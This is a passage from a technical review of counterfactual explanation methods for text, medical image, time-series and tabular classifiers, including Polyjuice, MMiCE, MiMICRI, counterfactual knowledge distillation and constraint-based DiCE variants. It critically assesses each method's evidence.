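where e_v and e_i are the embeddings of the new and old words. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary at every position. SparCAssist uses the part with e_i to decide which positions to try and the part with e_v to decide which word to put there. Because the estimate is only a straight-line approximation, the tool then runs the classifier on the best few results and chooses by the actual loss. Nothing in the formula concerns grammar or meaning, so HotFlip can propose any word that pushes the score the right way.

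The second way uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. The tool hides one rationale word and adds a statement of the target label. For example, "this movie is awesome" becomes "this movie is ____", with a statement that the review's sentiment is negative. The language model fills the gap with its most probable word. The tool repeats this for each rationale word and keeps the replacement with the lowest loss. These replacements are more likely to fit the sentence, but the language model proposes them without information about the classifier.

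The user chooses where the edits may go, but the program chooses the words, so this is a limited form of expert selection. A user who dislikes a replacement can give it a low rating or change the marked words and run the search again, but cannot pick the second-best word from a list. CheckList, a testing tool from 2020, comes closer to expert selection. According to Robeer and colleagues, it suggests changes to a text, and the user chooses among them and tests how they affect the output.

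SparCAssist users rate each counterfactual from 1 to 5 on whether the text is plausible, whether it is meaningful, and how far they agree with the classifier's new prediction. The tool calculates a risk score for the classifier by subtracting each agreement rating from 5 and averaging the results. Three counterfactuals with ratings of 5, 4 and 1 give (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.67. If "I love this movie" becomes "I hate this movie" and the label turns negative, the user agrees and the risk stays low. If only "movie" becomes "film" and the label turns negative, the risk goes up because the user disagrees. Zhang and colleagues call the agreement rating "faithfulness", but it measures whether the user thinks the classifier is right. A counterfactual that exposes a mistake therefore gets a low rating, even though it represents the classifier accurately.

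The default marking can miss words that affect the classifier under test, because ExPred, a separate model, chooses them. Zhang and colleagues open with a classifier that labels "the movie was awesome" positive and "the movie is awesome" negative, as an example of one that relies on words that should not matter. A model that picks out evidence of sentiment would probably mark "awesome" but not "was", so the tool would never try the replacement that reveals the fault unless the user suspected "was" and marked it by hand.

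Zhang and colleagues reported no user tests of the tool. They planned a user study to find out how many counterfactuals a reliable risk score needs, and hoped to collect a large set of plausible counterfactuals from crowd workers. It remained unknown whether the tool helps anyone find faults, and whether users' own markings produce better edits than ExPred's do.

### Asking for a particular kind of rewrite

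Replacing single words leaves out many changes a person would think of, such as adding a phrase or rearranging a sentence. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewrites of whole sentences and lets the user specify the kind of change and where to make it. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues made it by further training GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences.

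They labelled each pair with one of eight *control codes*, which name the type of change. For the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman", the negation code gives "is not embraced", the quantifier code gives "Three dogs", and the lexical code, which changes one word or noun phrase, replaces "embraced" with "attacked". Other codes insert, delete or replace a short phrase, swap parts of the sentence, or alter its grammar. A user can give the generator the sentence alone, the sentence with a code, or the sentence with a code and blanks where the changes should go.

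The codes make the requested change more likely but don't guarantee it. Wu and colleagues checked whether at least one of the top three rewrites contained the change. Adding the code raised the success rate from 5 to 47 per cent for negation, but only from 50 to 56 per cent for quantifiers. Some requests can't be met because of the sentence itself. For example, "the movie is good" has nothing to shuffle.

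To remove nonsense, the program scores each rewrite with the original GPT-2 and drops it if its log-probability is more than 10 points below that of the original sentence. Crowd workers judged samples from three tasks and thought that 78 per cent of the rewritten film-review sentences, 76 per cent of the questions and 86 per cent of the image captions were likely to come from a native speaker. So about one in five proposals would still waste an expert's time. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice as a comparison method and also found leftover markers for blanks in some of its output.

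Bhan and colleagues object that Polyjuice needs example pairs for training and that many classification problems have none. The objection is overstated for everyday English, since Polyjuice still produced usable rewrites when Wu and colleagues left out the available pairs for two of their three test tasks. It is more convincing for radiology reports, whose vocabulary and phrasing hardly appear in Wu's training pairs.

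Polyjuice also generates rewrites without using the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that these rewrites become explanations only when someone filters them by the classifier's predictions. The explanation therefore depends largely on which rewrites are chosen.

### Picking the rewrites that surprise

Wu and colleagues chose rewrites to correct a reader's false impression, not simply to flip the prediction. They based that impression on SHAP, a widely used method that gives each word a weight for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP estimates the weights by hiding words, so it can miss the effect of replacing them with other words.

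For each word t, the program compares the SHAP weight s(t) with the average effect of actually changing the word:

D(t) = [s(t) + Σ w · |f(x) − f(x′)|] / (n + 1)

The sum runs over the n rewrites x′ that change t, f is the predicted probability, and w is 1 divided by the number of words the rewrite changes. If a word has a SHAP weight of 0.05, and two rewrites that change only this word shift the probability by 0.9 and 0.6, then D(t) is 1.55/3, or about 0.52. This is far above the 0.05 that a reader of the weights would expect. The program looks for the word with the largest gap in each direction and shows an extreme rewrite for each.

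In one case, the classifier was 98 per cent confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in one question flipped the prediction, although SHAP had given "friend" little weight. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" left the prediction the same, although SHAP had given "depression" a high weight. The second rewrite is therefore not a valid counterfactual, but the reader learns just as much about the classifier from it.

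To test the selection, Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. In each round, participants saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction and the SHAP weights. They could then write up to ten counterfactuals and see the classifier's answer to each; on average, they wrote six. They then predicted the classifier's answers to six new counterfactuals. Two were random Polyjuice rewrites, two were rewrites that the program had picked as surprising, and two were written by hand by two other graduate students who had been asked for surprising ones.

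Participants got 45 per cent of the program's surprising rewrites wrong, give or take 6 points, which is little better than guessing. The hand-written ones also had a high error rate, but took one and a half to two hours to write for just 20 question pairs. An independent rater thought 95 per cent of the program's picks were likely to come from a native speaker, against 85 per cent of the hand-written ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the writers sometimes resorted to ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences to make the classifier err.

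The participants' own counterfactuals suggest why they did so badly. Of these counterfactuals, 84 per cent changed words in the top 15 per cent by SHAP weight, so participants mostly tested what the weights had already shown. One participant saw the prediction flip when "help" became "play with" and wrongly assumed it would also flip when "help" became "find". People who can write any change may still try only a few obvious ones, which is a good reason to show them varied candidates.

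The study was small and measured only how much new information the rewrites gave participants. It did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's output better after seeing them. The experts in the study specialized in machine learning, and they wrote counterfactuals or predicted answers. No one chose among Polyjuice's proposals.

Wu and colleagues show what such steering could look like in their own analysis. They asked for negated versions of 895 sentence pairs that a classifier had correctly called neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to contradiction about 43 per cent of the time, while starting the sentence with "No", as in "No woman is looking out the window", changed it 93 per cent of the time. This result led them to replace the subject of the sentence with a blank. The subjects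 "Two women", "Ten women" and "More than one person" got three different predictions, though all should have been neutral. An analyst limited to a fixed list of finished counterfactuals could not have followed up the first result in this way.

### Radiology reports without a radiologist

An expert's choice should matter most in specialised text. Benoit Cea's dissertation covers two such domains, Spanish radiology reports and hate speech in Chilean tweets, but its method, MMiCE, selects every edit automatically, without a radiologist or other specialist. The experiments also had no human participants, so there is no expert version to compare with the automatic one on validity, edit size or plausibility. The results are still a useful measure of what an automatic search achieves in these domains. Benoit Cea also presented a short paper based on this work at ICAART 2026, an artificial intelligence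 conference.

MMiCE extends MiCE, an earlier method for English text, and has two stages. In the first, a small language model called the editor learns the style of the domain. The program hides the 20 to 55 per cent of words in each training text that most influence the classifier, and the editor learns to restore them when given the label. In the second stage, the program hides influential words in the text to be explained and gives the editor the opposite label. The editor writes 15 versions, and the classifier checks them. The program hides fewer words in the next round if any version flips the prediction, and more if none does. After up to three rounds, it returns the version closest to the original that flips the prediction.

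The table gives the range over the settings Benoit Cea tried, with 1,000 texts for each dataset. The settings varied the editor, the language of the prompt and the measure of closeness. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a natural text should have a low value. It is a rough measure of plausibility based on data density.

| Texts | Predictions flipped | Perplexity of originals | Perplexity after editing |
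|---|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 100% | 256 | 311–338 |
| Chilean tweets | 99.2–99.8% | 1,072 | 1,443–2,575 |
| Spanish radiology reports | 85.6–99.7% | 166 | 310–364 |

Validity is close to solved here. The low figure for radiology comes from a setting that ranked words by how strongly they influenced a label and ignored the direction of that influence. A radiology report can have several labels at once (nodules, condensation and cysts in this dataset), so the program must remove one finding without switching to another. When Benoit Cea took direction into account, the average flip rate over six settings rose from 96 to 99 per cent.

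The evidence for plausibility is weaker. Editing roughly doubled the perplexity of the radiology reports, which is consistent with the invented word "arquial". But the measure is unstable. In one radiology setting, perplexity averaged 334 on 1,000 reports but 123 on a sample of 100, which is lower than for the unedited reports. A few extreme texts may dominate the averages.

Benoit Cea also tried to make the program sensitive to each domain's language. One of the closeness measures, MAUVE, compares the statistical profiles of the edited and original texts, so it should favour edits that sound like the domain. It gave the best single result on tweets. On radiology reports it had the worst average of the three measures, though the differences were small. Benoit Cea suspects that its underlying models do not cover medical terms well enough.

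The dissertation reports edit size only for film reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.13 to 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the original MiCE. Polyjuice did far worse, with a change of 0.99 and a flip rate of 0.03. The dissertation treats that rate as a percentage but gives flip rates elsewhere as fractions, so the true figure might be 3 per cent. The comparison disadvantages Polyjuice, which was trained on single sentences and short passages but tested here on whole reviews. In Wu and colleagues' own test on sentences, its average change was 0.25 on a similar scale.

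As in the search on bird photographs, a specialist could choose among the rewrites the program already produces, up to 180 in a round. The program keeps three, ranked by the probability of the target label and then by closeness. Benoit Cea names the lack of expert evaluation as a limitation, especially for medical reports.

### Edits written by hand

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of hand-written counterfactuals. Crowd workers edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment and revised sentence pairs for natural language inference. The purpose was to produce better training data, not to explain a particular classifier.

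The final datasets contain edits by 518 workers, and the study cost $10,778. The researchers inspected every revised review themselves over four weeks and rejected about 2 per cent. For the sentence pairs, three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9 per cent of the data.

Judging a proposed rewrite is faster than writing one. Wu and colleagues showed crowd workers an original text with three Polyjuice rewrites and asked them to label each rewrite or reject it as not fluent. Workers took a median of 10 seconds per rewrite, or about 36 seconds after the researchers removed careless workers and bad sentences. The researchers compare this with about two minutes to write a sentence by hand in the inference task, a saving of 70 per cent. The saving would be larger against Kaushik and colleagues' figure of about four minutes.

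The saving is smaller when only rewrites that change the label are useful. Polyjuice does not target a particular label, so, as *AutoCAD* (2022) notes, people still have to supply the label. Wu and colleagues had to discard between 40 and 63 per cent of the rewrites when they needed changed labels. At 36 seconds per rewrite, each usable text takes between 60 and 97 seconds. A specialist who also has to consider professional usage would presumably take longer than a crowd worker.

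The evidence on how varied people's edits are is mixed. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and found that, on average, the words both had changed made up only about a quarter of the words either had changed. The share was 42 per cent for the shortest reviews and 16 per cent for the longest. But *AutoCAD* cites work in which a lack of diversity in people's edits strengthened misleading patterns in the data. The two findings are compatible, because workers can edit different places and still use the same few devices. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common ones, such as swapping adjectives, hinting at sarcasm with quotation marks or changing the star rating. Wu and colleagues give the example of a writer trying to make "It is great for kids" negative, who will think of "not great" but may miss "great for no one".

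Wu and colleagues say that Polyjuice can miss complex changes that depend on context, and they recommend combining it with human writing. They also warn that users may accept its proposals too hastily and become less inventive, which could offset some of the variety the program adds.

Many hand-written edits don't change the classifier's prediction because the writers aim to change the label a reader would give. Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,700 original reviews and tested them on both original and revised reviews.

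| Classifier | Correct on original reviews | Correct on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear model of word counts) | 80% | 51% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small neural network) | 79% | 56% |
| BERT | 87% | 82% |

The right-hand column shows the share of revised reviews to which the classifier gave the label the writer intended. This is an upper limit on the share that could be valid counterfactuals, because the classifier may have mistakenly given some of the originals the same label. The support vector machine fails to give the intended label to about half the revisions. BERT does much better on reviews, and better still with more training data, but not on the inference task. Even after training on 500,000 sentence pairs, it correctly labelled only 54 per cent of the pairs in which a worker had revised the first sentence, compared with 90 per cent of the original pairs.

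Testing each text on the classifier would remove the failures, but it would not show the effects of edits the writers never tried. The linear models had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Kaushik and colleagues report that workers never edited such words, since a film's genre does not make a review favourable or unfavourable. Hand-written counterfactuals would therefore not reveal that these classifiers relied on genre. A program that tried replacements for every word could shortlist replacing "horror" with "romantic" and show the resulting change in score.

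## Choosing changes in medical images, signals and tables

An expert can accept or reject a changed word because words have meaning, but a single pixel or heart-trace reading means nothing on its own. Systems for images and signals therefore have to group the raw data into larger pieces for the expert to choose among, and the grouping method largely determines how realistic the results are. Tables are already divided into meaningful pieces, so the designer mainly has to decide how much freedom to give the user.

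### Replacing parts of the heart

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for explaining classifiers of heart scans, in which the pieces that can be changed are anatomical structures. The example classifier uses a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) video of the heart to predict whether the patient has high blood pressure. A segmentation program first outlines three structures in every frame: the cavity of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), the muscular wall around that cavity, and the cavity of the right ventricle.

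The user sees the scan to be explained and, below it, scans of other patients who got the opposite prediction. The user chooses which structures to replace and which patients to take the replacements from. Histograms of age and other patient data help the user narrow the choice. For a patient of 65, for example, the user can keep only scans of people of about that age, so that differences in age aren't mixed up with differences in anatomy.

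The tool then builds the new scan frame by frame:

1. Remove the pixels of the chosen structures from the original scan.
2. Line up the centre of each replacement structure with the centre of the one it replaces.
3. Copy the replacement's pixels, working outwards from the centre.
4. Run the classifier on the result.

Here a left ventricle can only replace a left ventricle, whereas the search on bird photographs, which also copied pieces from a second image, could put legs where a head had been. All other pixels stay the same, so a change in the prediction must come from the new structures or the seams around them.

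Guo and colleagues tried every combination of structures on 100 scans, 21 of which the classifier had labelled as high blood pressure. For each combination, they swapped the structures in both directions between each of the 21 scans and each of the other 79. This produced 3,318 recombined scans per combination and 23,226 in total.

| Structures replaced | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| Left cavity | 15.7% |
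| Left wall | 0% |
| Right cavity | 14.9% |
| Left cavity and left wall | 19.3% |
| Left wall and right cavity | 23.0% |
| Both cavities | 14.2% |
| All three | 23.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned real associations between the heart's structures and blood pressure, because replacing more structures generally flipped more predictions. The evidence for this is weak. Replacing both cavities flipped fewer predictions than replacing either one alone, and 76 per cent of predictions stayed the same even when all three structures were replaced. The classifier also performs poorly, despite its accuracy of 87 per cent. Its AUC is 0.65, which means that it scores a randomly chosen patient with high blood pressure above a randomly chosen patient without it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

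The zero for the left wall is the oddest result, because a thickened wall is one of the first things clinicians look for in severe high blood pressure. Guo and colleagues discussed the tool with two experts in three online meetings of about an hour each. One had been a paediatric cardiologist for nine years and performs heart MRI examinations, and the other was a data scientist who had spent eight years in brain imaging and had recently moved to heart imaging. The cardiologist explained that the wall encloses the cavity, so changing one changes the other. The copying method may add to the problem, since the wall is roughly a ring and its centre lies in the cavity.

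The experts therefore learned only a little about this classifier. The most surprising finding probably reflects the tool rather than the classifier, and the other findings show that the heart's structures affect a minority of predictions. But the experts saw how such swaps could expose a bad classifier. The cardiologist reasoned that if a classifier looked only at fat under the skin of the abdomen or chest, it wouldn't matter which part of the heart went into the image. The data scientist also valued the recombined scans that did not flip the prediction, and found the tool less technically demanding than heat maps, which colour the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The data scientist thought the patient filters were unnecessary if the classifier had not been given such information, while the cardiologist wanted to compare only people with similar clinical characteristics.

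The cardiologist's main complaint was that the images looked unrealistic ("that's not what a real person looks like"). One recombined heart had a double wall in the right ventricle, and another had its structures in disorder. Guo and colleagues had checked realism by running the segmentation program on a sample of recombined scans, and it found the structures without trouble. But the cardiologist pointed out that a double wall may not affect segmentation but would probably affect any analysis of the whole image. A prediction might then flip because of the extra wall rather than the new ventricle.

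Repairing such faults would also require changing the surrounding tissue, making the counterfactual less sparse. The data scientist added that the method suits organs with well-defined parts and would work less well on the folds of the brain. The experts judged scans that the researchers had prepared, so the study doesn't show whether hearts would look more realistic if a cardiologist chose the structures and source patients for a particular case.

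### Moving a heartbeat across a map

*Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim, 2024) uses an electrocardiogram dataset as its example. Each heartbeat is a series of 140 readings of a single variable, and a neural network sorts the heartbeats into five classes. The paper's tool shows each heartbeat as a dot on a map and lets the user move the dot.

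UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) draws the map by reducing the 140 readings to two coordinates so that similar heartbeats end up close together. The tool then colours the background by converting each position on a grid back into a series, running the classifier on it, and mixing the colours of the five classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Each frequently predicted class gets a region of its own colour.

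To make a counterfactual, the user drags a heartbeat's dot into another class's area of the map or clicks on an empty spot. The tool then computes a full series of readings that would belong at the new position, a step called *inverse projection*. It classifies this series, connects the old and new dots with a line, and plots the new curve for comparison with others. The user can also drag individual readings up or down in a separate plot, which shows the original curve in the background.

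Two coordinates can't hold the detail of 140 readings, so much of the new series has to be filled in and may differ from the original in ways the user never asked for. Dragging a dot just across a border is likely to produce a heartbeat typical of that spot, which may not be the closest one to the original that flips the prediction.

The tool also has maps of the classifier's *activations* (the outputs of one of its internal layers) and *attributions* (scores for how much each reading contributed to the prediction). For these maps, the inverse projection gives only a target, such as a set of activations, and the program adjusts a trial series step by step until it produces something close to that target. This works less well. Users may have to drag a dot some way past the border before the prediction flips, and series meant for the rarer classes often get the wrong prediction, partly because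 469 of the 500 training heartbeats belong to the two largest classes and only two to the smallest.

The paper's abstract claims "significant improvements in interpretability and user understanding", but the evidence is a set of examples the researchers worked through themselves. They report no user study and no cardiologist's opinion of the generated heartbeats. They judge a heartbeat's plausibility partly by how close its dot stays to other dots, which measures data density on the same map that produced the heartbeat. They acknowledge that series from the edges of the map are likely to be implausible, and that UMAP involves randomness, so another run can produce a different map.

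*HypperSteer* (Wang and Ma, 2020), an earlier tool for sequences, has the user change the values directly. Wang and Ma trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of records, with 37 features at each time step. The user sees the six most influential features as bar charts, drags the bars at chosen times, and asks for a new prediction. The tool also shows similar patients from the other class, so a user trying to change a prediction from death to survival can look at the record of a similar patient who survived.

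Wang and Ma's main example shows why the user needs medical knowledge. They found that setting a feature called "joint fluid" to between 0 and 15 in the last two hours would flip the prediction for most patients in the "dead" class. They describe this as a roughly 70 per cent chance of turning a dead patient alive, as classified by the network. But the network has learned only associations. Many patients have few joint fluid readings or none, so its predictions may depend on whether somebody ordered the test. Wang and Ma demonstrated the tool on patient records but did not test it with clinicians.

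### Setting the values in a table by hand

Feature Space Navigator, the tool with coloured sliders, gives users of tabular data the same direct control. With 20 features and 50 steps for each, recolouring the sliders after a move takes 1,000 runs of the classifier, which most classifiers can do almost instantly.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* illustrates the tool with an imaginary loan applicant from a German credit dataset. The applicant first asks for a smaller loan, which improves the score slightly but not enough. Changing the length of the loan as well flips the prediction. An automatic method might have found the same pair of changes, but only if its distance formula ranked them ahead of the alternatives.

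The thesis calls such formulas *cost functions*, meaning rules that assign a difficulty to every possible change, and objects to them on two grounds. First, the function stays fixed after the system goes into use. A lender's system might rate a degree as easier to get than a new job, and keep recommending degrees even though applicants keep choosing to change jobs. Second, the same function applies to everyone. How hard it is to change jobs depends on local employers, transport and whether the applicant looks after someone at home, none of which is in the lender's data. The thesis therefore drops the cost function and treats users as the experts on their own circumstances.

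These are good objections to a cost function fixed in advance for all users. They are weaker against one that adapts, as in the system by De Toni and colleagues, which estimates each user's difficulties from their choices.

Users who choose the changes themselves can still produce implausible results, as the thesis acknowledges. The sliders accept any combination of values, including ones that cannot occur together, and the program still reports when the prediction flips. MiMICRI and the heartbeat map build their results from real cases, but Feature Space Navigator uses no data beyond the range of each feature, so the user's common sense is the only safeguard. The thesis suggests visual cues or light warnings for unrealistic combinations as future work. It also says that exploring many sliders by hand can become tiring or confusing.

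Nobody has yet reported whether people do well with the tool. It first appeared in papers from 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 thesis still lists a user study as future work. Such a study could easily check the thesis's assumption that people will make fewer and more meaningful changes than an algorithm would. Researchers could also compare the tool with automatic methods by showing the same applicants a counterfactual they had made with the sliders and one from DiCE, and asking which they would act on. The thesis rules out a direct comparison because the tool has no cost function to optimize, but this comparison wouldn't need one.

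### A panel that interprets the changes

In all these tools, a person's choice determines the changed input. Experts can also interpret changes that a program has already made. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used experts in this way for eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; published in eBioMedicine in 2024).

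They first trained an image generator called StylEx alongside each classifier, so that the generator's internal settings would capture what the classifier responds to. A program then turned each setting up and down on many images and ranked the settings by how often they shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.15. For each of the top settings, called attributes, it produced pairs of images, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A shift of this size doesn't always change the predicted label, so not every image is a valid counterfactual in the strict sense.

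A panel of clinical specialists, social scientists and machine-learning engineers examined the pairs. The clinicians described what changed in the image, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. Some attributes were what a doctor would expect, such as the spokes that one type of cataract forms in the lens. Others suggested a problem with the classifier. For example, the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rose when the program thickened a person's eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex and age.

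The panel could not remove a change, only label it as a known sign, a possible discovery or a likely confounder (a feature that happens to occur with the condition in the data). An ophthalmologist asked to pick a realistic change that lowers haemoglobin might well have rejected the eyeliner as medically irrelevant, and the reader would never have learned about it. Labelling therefore suits an investigation of the classifier, but it produces a list of hypotheses, not an explanation of one patient's prediction.

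The hypotheses can be weakly supported. A classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays gave a lower probability that the patient was Black when the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at the hospital bedside, and Black patients are admitted to hospital more often, so the panel would have expected the opposite effect. It suggested that the dataset was unusual in having relatively more White patients among the bedside X-rays. Another explanation, based on curvature of the spine, also predicted the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes and that this attribute needs more investigation.

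The panel wasn't independent either, since it included six of the paper's sixteen authors. It could not interpret every attribute, and the generator sometimes produced unrealistic images when it changed a setting too much. Some of the classifiers were only moderately accurate. The one for poorly controlled blood sugar had an AUC of 0.70, and it led to one of the panel's more interesting ideas, that pale eyelid margins might be a subtle sign of gland disease linked to diabetes.

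### Judgements that correct the classifier

People can also judge finished counterfactuals to change the classifier. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, after a problem in work on rat ovaries. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's cues, and the name now refers to classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons.) Toxicity tests require specialists to count two types of follicle, the structures in which eggs develop. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, while a growing follicle has more layers and is usually bigger.

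The researchers' network classified the follicles accurately, but heat maps did not show how. Counterfactuals suggested that it relied on size, because the search turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by enlarging it without adding cells.

In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a person called the teacher views each original beside its counterfactual on a web page. The teacher marks the counterfactual as true if the feature that defines the class has changed, and as false if something else has. Both kinds join the training data, true ones with the new label and false ones with the old. The enlarged follicle, for instance, keeps the label "primordial", which teaches the network that size alone does not make a follicle a growing one. The network then trains again, and the cycle repeats. The search keeps changing each counterfactual until the network is 80 per cent confident of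 the new label, because examples on the decision boundary would hardly move that boundary.

The false counterfactual is the most useful one here. An expert selecting among counterfactuals would discard it, and the classifier would go on judging by size. A later version of the method, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), adds only the false counterfactuals to the training data. The teacher also judges only whether the right feature changed, whereas an expert choosing among edits would consider whether the change is feasible and whether it is the best of several.

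In the first follicle experiment, the researchers marked three rounds of 100 counterfactuals themselves. Afterwards, the search altered the granulosa cells instead of the follicle's size. The researchers had no unbiased set of follicles to test on, so their evidence was a comparison of pictures. In the 2025 version, average accuracy over four groups (small and large follicles of each type) rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 79.8 for the best rival method. The method also came first on three of the four other datasets.

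Most of this evidence, however, does not involve human judgement. In nearly all the 2025 tests, including the one on follicles, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. The 2023 paper acknowledges that anyone who had such data should train the classifier on them instead. Human teachers did about as well as the network on celebrity photographs with altered brightness in 2023, and improved a classifier of computer-generated squares in 2025, but neither task needs a specialist. When the marks were random, the classifier of squares fell to chance level. The gains therefore come from the teacher's knowledge and not just from the extra images, and a careless teacher could make a classifier much worse.

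Marking hundreds of pairs takes a specialist's time. The 2023 paper describes a faster method, in which a program arranges the counterfactuals on a map by the kind of change they make and the expert draws boxes around the false clusters. This works only if the map separates different kinds of change.

In the newest version, the teacher makes one decision for each kind of change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dictionary of directions in the internal representation of a large image model, where each direction corresponds to one visual feature. A program moves images along each direction and ranks the directions by how often this flips the classifier's prediction. The teacher sees a few before-and-after pairs for each of the top directions and marks the direction as real evidence or a confounder.

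The method was demonstrated on a classifier that tells railway freight cars from passenger cars. One direction that flipped its predictions was automatically labelled "tracks". Correcting the classifier along that direction raised its average accuracy over the groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The teacher needs to see the pairs because the automatic labels can mislead. The direction labelled "bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence, and "tracks" referred to a view straight down a receding line rather than rails in general. A teacher who relied on the labels could easily have marked "bin" as a confounder. Because the teacher makes one decision per direction, that mistake would have mislabelled every counterfactual made with it.

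## Replacing repeated choices with rules, learned preferences or model judges

An expert who chooses among proposed changes case by case repeats many of the same judgements. A physician who rejects a change of age from 60 to 15 for one patient will reject it for the next hundred. Experts are also difficult and expensive to recruit in sufficient numbers, which *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* gives as one reason researchers rarely use human ratings to compare methods. And people disagree, so the explanation an applicant gets can depend on who chose it. Researchers have therefore tried to store people's judgements and reuse them as rules, numerical preferences, or a model that imitates human ratings.

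Only some choices should carry over to the next case. The physician's rejection of the age edit applies to every patient, because nobody grows younger. But if the physician rejects an edit that lowers blood pressure because this patient can't tolerate the medication, the next patient may tolerate it. A log of accepted and rejected edits records both rejections the same way, because it leaves out the reasons.

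### Rules that block a step of the search

*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) builds an expert's rules into the gradient descent that DiCE uses to find its sets of counterfactuals. At each step, DiCE calculates how a slight increase in each feature would change its total loss, then moves every feature in the direction that lowers the loss. Afrabandpey and Spranger add a check before each move.

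Some of their rules say that a feature may only rise, or only fall. Others link two features. The rule education → age, for example, means that when education rises, age must rise too. For a linked pair i → j, the check comes down to

v = sgn(∂L/∂cᵢ) − sgn(∂L/∂cⱼ)

where c is the current version of the counterfactual and sgn gives the sign of a slope (1, 0 or −1). Some invented slopes show how it works.

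| Slope for education | Slope for age | Proposed step | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.1 | Raise both | 0 | Accept |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | Raise education, lower age | −2 | Reject |
| −0.8 | 0 | Raise education, leave age | −1 | Reject |

After a rejection, the program sets the slope for education to zero, so education stays fixed while other features may still change. Age can rise alone, since people grow older without studying. If both slopes were positive, education and age would fall together and v would be 0, so the program needs separate rules to keep either from falling.

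The check covers only the direction of a change, so a search could add a doctorate and one month of age without breaking the rule. Geng and colleagues wrote a condition that would exclude this, since it requires at least four more years of age for more education, but a comparison of signs can't express that condition.

Afrabandpey and Spranger got their rules from four data scientists who knew the datasets, and kept only those on which all four agreed. That left three rules for each dataset. The rules for the census income data were that age can only rise, that education can only rise, and that more education means a higher age.

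Even these few rules improved how people ranked the counterfactuals. Each of 18 participants saw five people whom the classifier had given the undesirable label. For each person, they ranked ten counterfactuals, five from ordinary DiCE and five from the version with rules, without knowing which version had produced each one. All 18 gave the rule-following counterfactuals a better average rank, and ranked one of them first 64.4 per cent of the time, against 35.6 per cent for ordinary DiCE. Participants ranked on validity, feasibility and desirability together, so the study can't show how the two versions differed on each one. Ordinary DiCE also ran without any constraints, although it allows users to set some.

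Personal preferences added less in another study, where 16 participants rated how hard each feature would be for them to change, from 1 to 5. The program used these ratings as weights in its distance measure. Ten of the 16 gave better average ranks to the counterfactuals that used their own ratings, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Many counterfactuals were identical with and without the ratings.

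### A graph of how features depend on one another

Bobek and colleagues' method, DANCE (Diverse, Actionable, and Knowledge-Constrained Explanations), lets an expert describe more than directions. It uses a graph in which arrows run from each feature to the features that depend on it. An arrow can carry a number, for a relation such as higher air pressure raising the boiling point. The graph can instead hold tables of probabilities, which can give an impossible combination a probability of zero. The expert may supply the whole graph, part of it, or nothing. A program learns the missing arrows from the data and removes any learned arrow that contradicts the expert.

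With numerical arrows, DANCE predicts each feature from those that point to it and penalises the difference:

plausibility penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − vᵢ)², where vᵢ = Σₚ w(p→i) · cₚ

Here n is the number of features, cᵢ is the value of feature i in the counterfactual, and w(p→i) is the number on the arrow from p to i. Suppose pressure and boiling point both range from 0 to 1, and the number on the arrow from pressure to boiling point is 0.8. A pressure of 0.5 gives a predicted boiling point of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so if the boiling point is 0.4, its term is 0. If the search raises the pressure to 1 and leaves the boiling point unchanged, the predicted boiling point becomes 0.8 and the term grows to (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

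DANCE adds this penalty to others for distance, the number of changed features and similarity among the counterfactuals. It can therefore select a candidate that slightly violates a relation if the candidate scores well on the other penalties. It rejects a candidate outright only for breaking a hard limit, such as by changing a feature that the expert has locked.

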